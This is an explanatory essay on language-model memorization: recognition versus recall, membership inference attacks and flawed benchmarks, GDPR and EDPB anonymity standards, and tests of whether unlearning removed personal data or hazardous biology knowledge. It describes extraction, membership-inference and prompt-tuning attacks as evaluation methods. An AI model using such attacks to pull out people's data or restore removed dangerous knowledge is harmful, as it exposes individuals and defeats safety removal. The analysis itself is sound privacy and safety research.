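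Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, ran an early controlled study of this kind, modelled on the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1967 experiment on how well people recognize sentences. Orhan collected sentences from blog posts too recent for the models to have already trained on, then randomly drew 600 study sentences and 600 foils. Orhan trained nineteen models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on the study sentences one, two or three times. After one exposure, almost all the models distinguished the study sentences from the foils with very high accuracy, well above the estimate for people. After two exposures, their accuracy was nearly perfect.

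To test whether the models remembered the wording or only the gist, Orhan also used foils that paraphrased the original or changed one word, such as "obligation" to "duty". Accuracy was lower but still very high. These results are weaker evidence than the first, because another language model wrote the foils. A blogger's own word may sound more natural than its replacement, and Orhan does not report how often the models preferred the originals before studying them. A fairer design trains the model on one of two paraphrases chosen at random, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues did in *Hubble* (2025).

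The models also studied sequences of 25 random words from *Moby Dick*. After one exposure, they assigned these sequences higher probability than unseen ordinary sentences, reversing their initial preference. Part of the reversal came from ordinary sentences becoming less probable, so the models may have learned to expect random words in general. But a general expectation can't explain why they also distinguished studied random sequences from unstudied ones.

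### Recognition outlasts recall

Orhan tested recall on the same material by giving the models the first half of each sentence and letting them complete it with greedy decoding. After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models recalled ordinary sentences very well but were near chance on random words. Most models needed three exposures to recall ordinary sentences almost perfectly.

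Orhan then took one model, GPT-J, after three exposures and continued training it on news sentences. Recall of the studied sentences dropped steeply within about ten training updates and more slowly after that, but the model still recalled some of them almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. Recall of random words fell to chance after about ten updates, but the model could still tell studied random sequences from unstudied ones. Recognition thus showed that the model retained something of items it could no longer recall, as savings did in Nelson's relearning experiment.

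These experiments show how much a model can keep from one exposure, but not how much it usually keeps. Orhan searched for the batch sizes and *learning rates* (how far each training update changes the weights) that gave the best memory, in about 20,000 runs overall. Developers instead choose these settings to make a model good at predicting text in general.

### Recognition on a whole training corpus

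Membership inference applies the recognition test to a model's ordinary training. Researchers call the texts in the training data *members* and all others *non-members*. The tester often has only one text, with no natural counterpart to compare it with, so they score it and call it a member if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score is the loss. A second method, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, commonly the bottom 20%, because an unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. A third subtracts the model's loss from that of a *reference model* that was not trained on the text, which corrects for how predictable the text is in general. The invented figures below show all three scores for the end of the boathouse sentence, which was in the model's training data, and for a polite phrase from an email that was not.

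| Score, in bits per token | "blue barometer in the hall" (member) | "thank you for your time" (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss on the least likely fifth of tokens | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Reference model's loss minus this model's loss | 3.8 | 0.0 |

The first two scores make the unseen phrase look more familiar than the boathouse sentence. Only the comparison with a reference model ranks them correctly, and it requires a suitable reference model. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) found such comparisons highly fragile when the reference model's training data differed from the target model's. It instead compares a text's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies, which are much like Orhan's foils with one word changed.

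Researchers usually summarize a score by the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, as in human recognition experiments. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so it can be compared directly with accuracy in Orhan's first experiment. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. In the simplest signal detection model, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.36.

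An average over all thresholds can mislead anyone who wants to accuse a developer of using a particular document. False accusations matter more in that case, so many studies also report the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### Foils that give the answer away

Developers of large models rarely set aside a random part of their data before training, so researchers have often collected non-members afterwards. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages written after the start of 2023 as non-members. A model trained in between will usually predict the newer pages less accurately because they contain new names and events, even if it never trained on the older pages in the test.

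Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well members of a training set could be identified without consulting a language model. They trained a simple classifier on the words in WikiMIA's pages. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack had identified 43.2%. Checking only the dates mentioned in each page identified 52.3%. They found that such blind methods beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks they examined.

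Narrowing the gap in dates between seen and unseen text helps but may not be enough. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker used for one conference's submissions. GPT-4's release and the conference's deadline were both that March.

Differences in style can also bias the result in the opposite direction. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) reports that several attacks fell below chance when researchers replaced human-written foils with machine-written ones, because the models scored the machine-written text as more familiar than their own training data. The paraphrases in Orhan's experiment may therefore have made the test harder instead of easier. Measuring the models' preferences before training would have shown whether they did.

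Cleaning the data can also introduce differences between members and non-members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that researchers often remove duplicates from the non-members by a different procedure from the one used on the training data. In some benchmarks built this way, a classifier that only counts words separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.86. Leaving duplicates in can make the two sets too similar. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found substantial overlap between the Pile's training text and the text its creators had set aside, so some supposed non-members contain passages that the model has seen.

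### Results with fair foils

Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by testing a model saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts used just after the model is saved are of the same kind as those used before. The earlier texts serve as members and the later ones as foils. Blind classifiers did no better than chance on these sets. Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights also did no better than chance, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513. But the standard error was about 0.013, so the tests could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

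Luo and colleagues' study of personal data found little more. They ran eight attacks on short passages in 25 languages that contained email addresses, and nearly all the AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60. They report the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, so an AUC of 0.42 appears as 0.58 and no result can be below 0.5. With about 500 members and 500 non-members per language, chance alone would give an average of about 0.515. Each attack also scores the whole passage of 50 to 150 tokens, so a stored address could have little effect on the score.

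Scores that take little compute might miss real differences between seen and unseen text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore ran one of the strongest known attacks, which takes far more compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights each. Each attack used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the texts, so every text was in the training data of some reference models and missing from that of others, as in Zhang and colleagues' measure of counterfactual memorization. The attack compares the tested model's loss on a text with the losses of both groups to estimate which group it resembles more.

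When the models had trained on each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on model size. This is clearly better than chance but far below the accuracy in Orhan's experiments, where the models had also seen each sentence only once.

### Why one exposure can leave a strong trace or a faint one

An experiment on OLMo 2 1B helps explain the difference. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining, replacing about 0.1% of them with new documents. They matched the documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which one of each pair the model would see. As a reference, they used the developer's own version of the model, trained on the same data in the same order but without these documents.

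Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, training once on one document in each pair lowered its loss by an average of 0.032 bits per token relative to its partner. The trained document's loss fell more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. When Banaei and colleagues compared all members with all non-members, the AUC was 0.767 with the reference model and 0.519 with the loss alone. The best score without a reference model reached an AUC of 0.566.

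So the documents had left a trace, but a loss score can hardly detect it, because documents differ in difficulty by far more than 0.032 bits per token. Orhan's models chose correctly between unrelated sentences by loss alone, so a single exposure must have changed a sentence's loss by more than most sentences naturally differ. The most likely reason for such a large change is that Orhan tuned the learning rates.

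Banaei and colleagues also tracked the drop in loss over time, in a run where the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates initially lowered the loss by 0.12 bits per token, but only 21% of that effect remained at the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 lowered it by only 0.03 bits, and 82% of that remained. Both groups ended at about 0.026 bits, so a test of the finished model alone would have suggested that it forgot nothing. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other studies, where a text's probability rises sharply after the first exposure and then gradually declines.

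With a different training schedule, a model can forget texts it saw early. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, a model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training showed no memory of them at the end. Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen late in training were generally easier to identify. Orhan's first tests came immediately after the study phase, which favoured recognition. Recency can't fully explain recognition, though, because GPT-J still recognized its sentences after 100,000 further updates, having seen them three times at a learning rate chosen to help it remember them.

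The number of exposures also has a large effect. Wei and colleagues inserted texts between zero and 256 times at random into the training data of a model with eight billion weights. These are the AUCs for the loss score, with the texts inserted zero times as foils:

| Copies in training data | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
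| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Hayes and colleagues saw the same tendency when they repeated the training data. For a 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. All these models are small by the standards of 2026. Wei and colleagues' eight-billion-weight model memorized texts after fewer repetitions than their one-billion-weight model, so current models may memorize more from a single exposure.

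The coin flips mattered even with an almost ideal reference model. Scientific papers made up about 90% of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted, and papers that the model had not trained on also became easier to predict, by 0.061 bits per token. This was almost twice the 0.033 bits that a paper gained from being in the training data. When the foils were posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified sets of 13 unseen papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers would not help, since the foils would still not be scientific papers.

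Combining documents greatly improves detection when the foils are properly matched. Banaei and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990 by averaging the scores of 20 members and 20 non-members. For single documents, the reference-model test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### How much the full text gives away

A recognition test can succeed on such faint traces because the tester supplies the whole text. The model has to provide only one bit of information to choose correctly between two texts, but every bit that the prompt leaves out to recall a 50-token passage. The tester also supplies the correct earlier tokens at each position, so a wrong first choice such as "door" does not affect the model's later predictions.

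An unseen 50-token passage might take 125 bits to specify after its prefix. If one exposure saves 0.032 bits per token, the total falls by 1.6 bits. This makes the passage three times as probable, but the chance of generating it is still negligible. A recognition test can add up such small savings over thousands of tokens, whereas recall needs large savings within one passage.

Hayes and colleagues confirmed that an attack can recognize a training text that the model is very unlikely to generate. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack most confidently called members, 713 were members. They then checked how likely the model was to generate the second 50 tokens of each from the first 50. Even the member that was easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Successful recognition is therefore poor evidence that anyone could extract a text. A recognition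 test also requires the tester to have the text already.

The tokens a tester scores determine what a failed recognition test implies about recall. Suppose the tester supplies the true prefix, scores only the target, and finds it no more probable than matched unseen targets. Prompting with that prefix then can't provide evidence of memory either, because the probability of generating the target is the one the tester just measured. A different prompt might still provide evidence, as it did with the chat model that seemed to reveal almost nothing.

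Most membership tests score the entire document, so their failure is much weaker evidence that the model stored nothing. As with counterfactual scores, a stored detail such as Dana's booking reference barely changes the average for a long email. The loss score would probably miss it, though comparison with a close reference model might catch it. The AUC can also hide a few strong memories. If a model had memorized 1% of the members perfectly and kept no trace of the rest, the AUC could be as low as 0.505, even though someone could extract every memorized text.

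A model can recall a text and still fail to recognize it out of context, as Tulving's students did. It might correctly complete "Dana's ferry booking reference is" but, when shown the reference alone, give it no higher probability than any other string of twelve random characters. The tester should show the reference in its original sentence and score only the reference.

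## What the measures support in claims about privacy

A memorization test measures what one procedure recovers from a model, while a privacy claim is about what people can learn about others. The same test result can refute one privacy claim and be almost irrelevant to another. The table matches four common claims to the measures that come closest to testing them. A test "succeeds" here if it recovers or detects something.

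| Claim | Closest measure | If the test succeeds | If the test fails | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds no personal data | Probability of personal details, compared with matched unseen details | The claim is false | The tested prompts found no trace of the tested details | Accepting a false claim |
| A stranger cannot get personal data out | Extractable memorization, with a stated number of attempts | The claim is false, unless the matches are chance | This attack did not work | Accepting a false claim |
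| Someone who knows part of a record cannot get the rest | Discoverable memorization, with sampling | The claim is false, whether the model recalled or guessed | Strong evidence for that prompt | Mistaking a guess for stored data |
| Nobody can detect a person's presence in the training data | Membership inference with randomly chosen foils | The claim is false for those records | A stronger attack may still work | Accepting a false claim |

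### Why failed tests differ in strength

The claim that a model holds no personal data covers every person and every prompt, so failed attempts to extract data can't prove it, though a single stored phone number would refute it. Suppose testers draw 10,000 people at random from the training data, try to recover a detail about each and get none. They would still see this result about one time in twenty if 0.03% of the people in the data had a recoverable detail, which would be 30,000 people out of 100 million.

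The claim that a general-purpose chatbot contains no personal data is usually false, and no test is needed to show this. A model that can name a country's prime minister holds personal data about that politician, even if it didn't learn the name from any single document. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, states in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model cannot count as anonymous if its developer designed it to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training.

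The claim that strangers can't extract private data is narrower, but a failed attack is still weak evidence that the next one will fail. The chat model that seemed to reveal almost nothing produced more than 10,000 memorized passages after a change of prompt. The claim also has to specify what the stranger can access, because filters and usage limits don't stop someone who has downloaded the weights. The opposite error, mistaking an invented string for a leaked one, is a risk mainly with short strings such as phone numbers, because some invented numbers will be real by accident.

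Prompting with true prefixes closely imitates a former employee who kept the first page of a confidential letter, though it may seem artificial as a test of what strangers can do. A failed extraction is also more informative in the employee's case. If the tester calculates that a target has a one in a trillion chance of following that page, a million attempts would produce it with a probability of about one in a million. This result holds only for that wording and sampling method. Someone who remembers the gist of the page would write a different prompt, so the tester should also try paraphrases.

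The ability to detect a person's presence in a collection matters most when the collection itself is sensitive, such as letters from a clinic. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the milder example of a dataset built from a rowing club's records. Anyone who works out that Alex's data went into it learns that Alex is a member.

A failed membership test is weak evidence of privacy if the attack was weak. Banaei and colleagues detected members far better with a reference model than with loss alone, and better still by combining documents. A patient with twenty letters in the data may therefore be detectable even if no single letter is, and a test that scores letters one at a time would miss this.

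Only the training method can support this claim for everyone at once. *Differential privacy* adds carefully measured noise during training, which limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. The limit has two parameters, ε and δ, and it applies to every possible membership attack:

hit rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack with a false-alarm rate of 1% can identify more than about 2.7% of the records in the training set. But the guarantee applies to whatever the developer counted as one record. If each record was a document and a patient appears in twenty of them, ε for that patient is 20, and the limit is too high to offer any meaningful protection.

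### One address from three points of view

Suppose a company called Fernhill forms each employee's email address from their first name, last name and a two-digit number, and this format is public. A tester finds that a model produces marta.lindqvist84@fernhill.example when the prompt contains Marta's name and employer. The model doesn't produce the address when the prompt contains only one of these facts or makes a generic request for email addresses.

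A stranger must know Marta's name and employer to prompt the model for her address, but could find both on a networking site. Without the model, the stranger could try the hundred possible endings and would need about 50 attempts on average. If the model ranks 84 first, the stranger needs only one. If Fernhill's addresses had no numbers, the model would save no effort, because the stranger's first guess would be right without it.

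A colleague can look Marta up in the company directory, so the model discloses nothing to them by producing her work address. But the colleague is a greater threat to other details, because someone who has worked with Marta for years may know her birthday, her street and how she begins her emails, all of which could serve as cues for a private phone number. The EDPB includes friends and colleagues among the people who may be able to identify someone, because they often have extra information even when they lack access to the data. With a public chatbot, they also have access. A test for this risk should put what a colleague knows in the prompt and choose a target that the colleague does not know.

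A regulator has to ask whether people could realistically obtain the cue and whether the model's answer depends on data about Marta. In this case people could obtain the cue. To test whether the answer depends on her data, the regulator could prompt the model with the names of employees who joined Fernhill after the model's training ended. If the model gets the digits right for 60 of 100 earlier employees and one of 100 later ones, it has stored most of the 60. If Fernhill's addresses were plain and the model got 90 right in each group, there would be no sign that it had stored any of them. A regulator also has to look beyond the average, because the law protects each person separately.

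### The dispute over correct guesses

Luo and colleagues argue that when a model works out an address from a name, it reveals nothing it has stored. They object to counting such cases as memorization partly because some privacy methods edit a model to remove the addresses it has "leaked" without checking whether it had memorized them. If the model only guessed Marta's plain address, this editing cannot help, because there is no stored copy to remove.

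They also conclude that the practical risk to privacy is low, but the absence of memorization does not establish this. A stalker who obtains a correct address can use it regardless of how the model arrived at it. Their study covers only what models reveal through their outputs after pretraining, so it leaves out personal data that developers add in later training and attacks that use the weights.

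The opposing view is that a confirmed guess harms the person just as much as a recalled fact. Hayes and colleagues supply an important part of the argument, though they write about extraction rather than guesses from names. They point out that attackers can often check sensitive details by outside means, as a hacker might with credit card numbers. An attacker who needs several attempts may then do as much damage as one who succeeds immediately. Checking can be very easy, since an email to a wrong address often bounces and the person who answers a phone may give their name.

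Suppose an attacker asks a model for the phone numbers of 100,000 people, and each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right. About 100 answers will be correct. If the attacker can check the answers, they end up with about 100 confirmed numbers. Otherwise, they have a list that is about 99.9% wrong and can't tell which entries are real.

More attempts make this much worse. With a thousand independent samples per person, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, which is some 63,000 people. Hayes and colleagues describe the sampled outputs as an *anonymity set*, meaning that the true answer is hidden among wrong ones. An attacker can remove this protection by checking each output, but might have to check up to 100 million answers, so a phone company or website that blocks repeated checks can prevent as much harm as a limit on prompts.

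The EDPB also treats the ability to recognize a correct guess as decisive. In one of its examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of a large organization's employees but gets only one right, and nobody can tell which one except by guessing. The EDPB does not consider this technique effective enough to make the data personal. By the same reasoning, an easy way to check the salaries could change that conclusion.

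Marta is equally exposed whether the model recalled her address or guessed it, but removing her data helps only against recall. Having the model refuse to give out private contact details helps in both cases. The model is also less to blame for a guess that anyone could make with a simple program.

A privacy assessment can separate what a model stored about people from what the prompt and general knowledge reveal by testing a simple program and two models with the same facts and the same number of attempts. Suppose the program finds 50% of a group's addresses, a model trained without data about those people finds 55%, and a model trained with it finds 80%. Anyone with the program and the same facts could already find half the addresses. The model's general knowledge adds five percentage points, and what it stored about these people adds 25. Reporting all three rates avoids exaggerating the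 leak while still showing how easily people can find the addresses.

### What European law asks of a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identified or identifiable person and exempts anonymous information. A developer therefore has a strong reason to claim that a model is anonymous. According to the European Data Protection Board, the GDPR would not apply to running an anonymous model if running it involved no personal data, even if the developer had trained it unlawfully on personal data.

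The 2024 opinion requires regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it, including by probabilistic means, must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used in training. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant for each of those people. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and any extra information they could get.

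Extractable memorization with a stated number of attempts comes closest to this wording, because it allows an outsider to choose any prompt and accounts for repeated sampling. Discoverable memorization is also relevant when an attacker could plausibly know the beginning of a record. But both measures are usually averaged over passages, while the opinion covers each person individually. Both also count only correct training text, while the EDPB notes that people may also extract inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically. For example, a false statement about Marta's health could be personal data even though no memorization test would count it.

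Passing tests is not enough to establish anonymity. The EDPB warns regulators that resistance to well-known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. It also expects regulators to consider direct access to the model, which an output filter does not prevent. Regulators may ask for less testing of an internal model that only employees can use than of a public one. Developers should document who tested the model, how, and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation and other evidence that the anonymization was effective, it may find that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

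The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymization cite the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* to explain that the same information can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on who can identify the people in it. Information about Marta may therefore be personal data for her colleague but anonymous for a stranger. The guidelines cover anonymization in general but also mention AI models. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

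Under the draft, an inference about a person counts against anonymity only if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data being assessed, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. Ideally, the assessor traces how the inference arose. If that is impossible, the EDPB proposes a comparison. For an inference about John Smith, let D be the original data, D′ the same data without anything about him, and A the process that turns data into the product under assessment. If the inference can be drawn equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it does not come from his data.

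If A is the training of a language model, this is very close to counterfactual memorization. The main difference is that the EDPB's comparison removes everything about a person, while the usual measure removes one document. If forty news articles name a man's employer, each article could therefore have a counterfactual score near zero even though the model holds personal data about him.

Under the draft, Marta's plain address would probably not count against the model, but the stored 84 would. This partly supports Luo and colleagues, but it does not make the guessed address anonymous. In an EDPB example, someone infers from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. The statement remains anonymous, but the inference is personal data. Likewise, a company whose chatbot writes out Marta's address may be handling personal data even if the model contained none.

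Where retraining is impractical, the draft lets the assessor show instead that general knowledge or population data would have been enough for the inference. Results for employees who joined after the model was trained could serve as evidence of this.

Legislators have also considered changing the definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed a revised definition in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A February 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the revision, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Council agreed on its negotiating position in October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition and goes next to negotiations between the EU institutions.

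### Memorization rates in model reports

Developers often publish a memorization rate in the report introducing a new model. Hayes and colleagues cite examples including 2024 reports on Google's Gemini and Gemma and Meta's Llama models. These reports measure discoverable memorization, typically with one greedy attempt per passage. Hayes and colleagues warn that such rates could differ substantially from what users encounter, since users can sample many times.

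A low memorization rate can still represent a great deal of text. Suppose a model trained on ten trillion tokens can complete 0.1% of random 50-token passages from its training data. That is about 200 million of 200 billion passages. Many would be copies of the same licences, quotations and web page headings, so the figure does not show that the model has memorized 200 million different things.

The overall rate could also stay low even if the model had memorized every phone number in its training data. If one passage in a thousand contained a phone number, completing all of them would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the rate. A developer who wants to support a privacy claim should therefore report a separate rate for passages with personal details, score only those details, and give the rate for matched details that weren't in the training data. The overall rate is more useful for comparing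 two versions of a model on the same passages with the same settings, though sampling can still change the ranking.

Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend a number of attempts or an acceptable probability of extraction, because the right values depend on the information being extracted. A developer may not mind if users can easily extract a stock phrase, but the same probability could be unacceptable for a home address. They suggest choosing a number of attempts higher than an attacker could make, and possibly enforcing it by limiting how often each user can query the model. A developer who releases the weights can't enforce such a limit, so the number has to be based on how many attempts an attacker could run on their own computers.

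## What the measures support in claims that knowledge was removed

When a test finds a private detail in a model, the person concerned may ask the developer to remove it. Developers also try to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They check the result with the same kinds of tests, which can miss text the model still stores and so make a failed removal look complete. A test can also supply the answer or teach it to the model, in which case a successful removal may look like a failure.

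### The standard of comparison

Unlearning starts from a finished model and divides its training data in two. The *forget set* is the part whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is everything else. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe the standard aim, which comes to this if U is the unlearning procedure:

U(model trained on forget set + retain set) ≈ model trained on retain set only

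Researchers call the model on the right the *retain model*. It is the control from counterfactual memorization, except that its training data leaves out a set of documents instead of just one.

By this standard, the right score after unlearning is usually above zero. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 passages in the forget set, and the retain model completes 15 because they are licences and famous quotations that also appear in other texts. An unlearned model should complete about 15 too. If it completes none, it has lost text it was supposed to keep. Suppressing text too strongly can also reveal what someone tried to remove, because the model gives that text an unusually low probability. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods, and the one that suppressed the forget set most strongly had the worst privacy score because its behaviour was so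 unlike the retain model's.

Retraining a large model for every removal request costs far too much. A developer can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and later retrain only the affected one, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider this rarely practical for large language models. Most methods instead adjust the weights of the trained model. The simplest reverses the usual training updates on the forget set, making its text less probable. Because these methods don't retrain a model without the forget set, testers have no retain model to compare against, and many just check whether the adjusted model still gives the old answers.

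### When the model stops answering

Reverse training lowers the same quantity that the true-prefix test measures, so the model can fail the test while most of the passage is still stored. In the boathouse example, the trained model gave "blue" a probability of 1/4 and needed six bits for the whole target, compared with 25 bits for a model that had never seen the sentence. Suppose unlearning cuts the probability of "blue" to 1/4,096 and changes nothing else. The target now takes 16 bits, or about 65,000 attempts on average, so any ordinary completion test will fail to produce it. That is still nine bits fewer than the never-trained model needs.

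Stronger suppression could hide even this difference. If the probability of "blue" fell to one in a trillion, the whole target would take about 44 bits and look less familiar than an unseen sentence. To find the difference, the tester would have to look at the tokens separately. Given "blue", the other four words would take four bits under the unlearned model and 19 under the never-trained model.

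A model can also keep a fact and lose only its wording. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, usually writes in. Before unlearning, it answered with the training sentence, which says that she writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards, it answered "She mainly writes in English." A standard measure of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20, although both answers named English. Li and colleagues explain that the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one wording raises the probability of others. Most of the increase goes to wordings that were already likely, which are often paraphrases.

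But English is an easy guess, especially when the question is in English. A model that had never read about this author might well have given the same answer, so the example proves that the score was misleading but not that the fact was still stored. A correct answer that was harder to guess would be better evidence that it was.

In another example, the unlearned model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". All three scores fell to zero, as they would if the model had completely forgotten the parents' jobs. But a model that can't produce a sentence would also score zero if it still stored that information.

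### When the answers come back

Testers therefore try harder to recover the answers, using specially tuned prompts or a little further training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests may supply the knowledge that testers then report finding, a problem called *information injection*.

The first experiment by Feng and colleagues uses TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on the remaining questions, which they describe as being about different people. That description is accurate only if they kept all ten questions about each author on the same side of the split. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no stored knowledge of these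 authors to recover and must have learned patterns that the questions share. For example, correct answers may be worded differently from wrong ones.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a retain model trained on TOFU without the forget set still correctly answered many questions about the missing authors, including some that seem hard to guess. If an unlearned model answers such questions after further training on other authors, it may have worked out the answers as the retain model did.

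Even false text can raise a score. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, 1,273 four-option biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When they gave filtered models biology papers altered to contain deliberate errors, the scores often went up. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, but the papers were meant to mislead. A tester who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the models had recovered real knowledge.

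### Could the prompt contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues make the same argument about prompts, using an experiment by Łucki and colleagues (2024). That experiment tuned a single prompt of 100 tokens on fewer than ten questions and placed it before every question in WMDP-Bio. An unlearned model then got nearly 55% right. Feng and colleagues compare the information needed for this score with the information the prompt could hold:

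needed: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Picking one of four options takes two bits, and 32,000 is roughly the size of the model's vocabulary. Because the two totals are so close, the researchers conclude that the prompt may already have contained enough information to produce the correct answers.

The first line overstates the need, because it charges two bits for every correct answer, including those a guesser would get for nothing. With four equally likely options, guessing alone gives 25%. If a is the accuracy, the least information that can produce it is:

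bits per question = log₂ 4 − [a × log₂(1/a) + (1 − a) × log₂(3/(1 − a))]

The part in square brackets is the uncertainty about the correct answer remaining after the model chooses, if its errors follow no pattern. At 25% accuracy, which is chance level, the result is zero. At 55%, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.71, so each choice supplies 0.29 bits, or about 380 bits over 1,300 questions.

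The prompt therefore had room for almost four times as much information as was needed, so the worry about capacity is stronger than Feng and colleagues' figures suggest. But searches for prompts use only part of a prompt's capacity. If this search used an eighth, as Fort's results suggest for a small model, the prompt could carry about 190 bits, half of what was needed.

A more serious objection is that whoever tuned the prompt had almost no answers to put in it. The tuning used ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 20 bits. It didn't use the other 1,290 or so, and a prompt can't hold information that was unavailable when it was made, whatever its capacity. Other answers could have entered indirectly, because the tuning also used the model from before unlearning, which could answer many of the questions. But it used that model only on the chosen examples, and nothing in the procedure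 favored prompts that carried answers to other questions.

The two remaining explanations are more likely. The prompt may have restored access to stored knowledge, or it may have led the model to use a rule that works on many questions. Such a rule can take only a few bits to state, such as always choosing the longest answer, which O'Brien and colleagues found gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right.

Feng and colleagues support their view with a second experiment. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, meaning it had learned those particular questions. They tuned a prompt on this copy using seven questions, then gave the prompt to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. They interpret this as knowledge passing from the overfitted copy into the prompt.

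The same objection applies, because the tuning used only seven of the questions. The original model also hadn't undergone any unlearning, so it may already have stored many of the answers and needed the prompt only to help it select the right letter. The experiment shows that a tuned prompt can raise a score a great deal, but it doesn't show where the extra correct answers came from.

Repeating the whole procedure on a model that never trained on the material would show where the unlearned model's score comes from. The tester would use the same tuning questions, prompt length and amount of searching, and give the tuning process access to the same original model. If the never-trained model also reached about 55%, the prompt or the question format would explain the score. If it barely improved, the unlearned model's score must depend on something still in its weights.

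### Letters or words

The form of the answer can affect the score as much as the prompt does. In the usual multiple-choice test, the tester gives the model all four options and checks which letter it assigns the highest probability. The tester can instead leave out the options and score the words of the answers. Feng and colleagues gave an unlearned model a tuned prompt, and it got 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when they scored its generated answers. They suggest the prompt may have improved the model's handling of multiple-choice questions without recovering much knowledge.

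How bad 26.3% is depends on the scoring. Feng and colleagues call the task open-ended generation, for which a guesser would score close to zero. But they define text scoring as picking the most probable of the four answer texts, which would give a guesser 25%. In that case, the prompt recovered practically nothing in this format.

Even so, the low score on written answers doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Choosing a letter is a recognition test that requires at most two bits of information, while writing an answer may require dozens. A weak trace of the knowledge could therefore help a model choose the right letter but not write the answer. The prompt was also tuned for letters and may be a poor cue for anything else.

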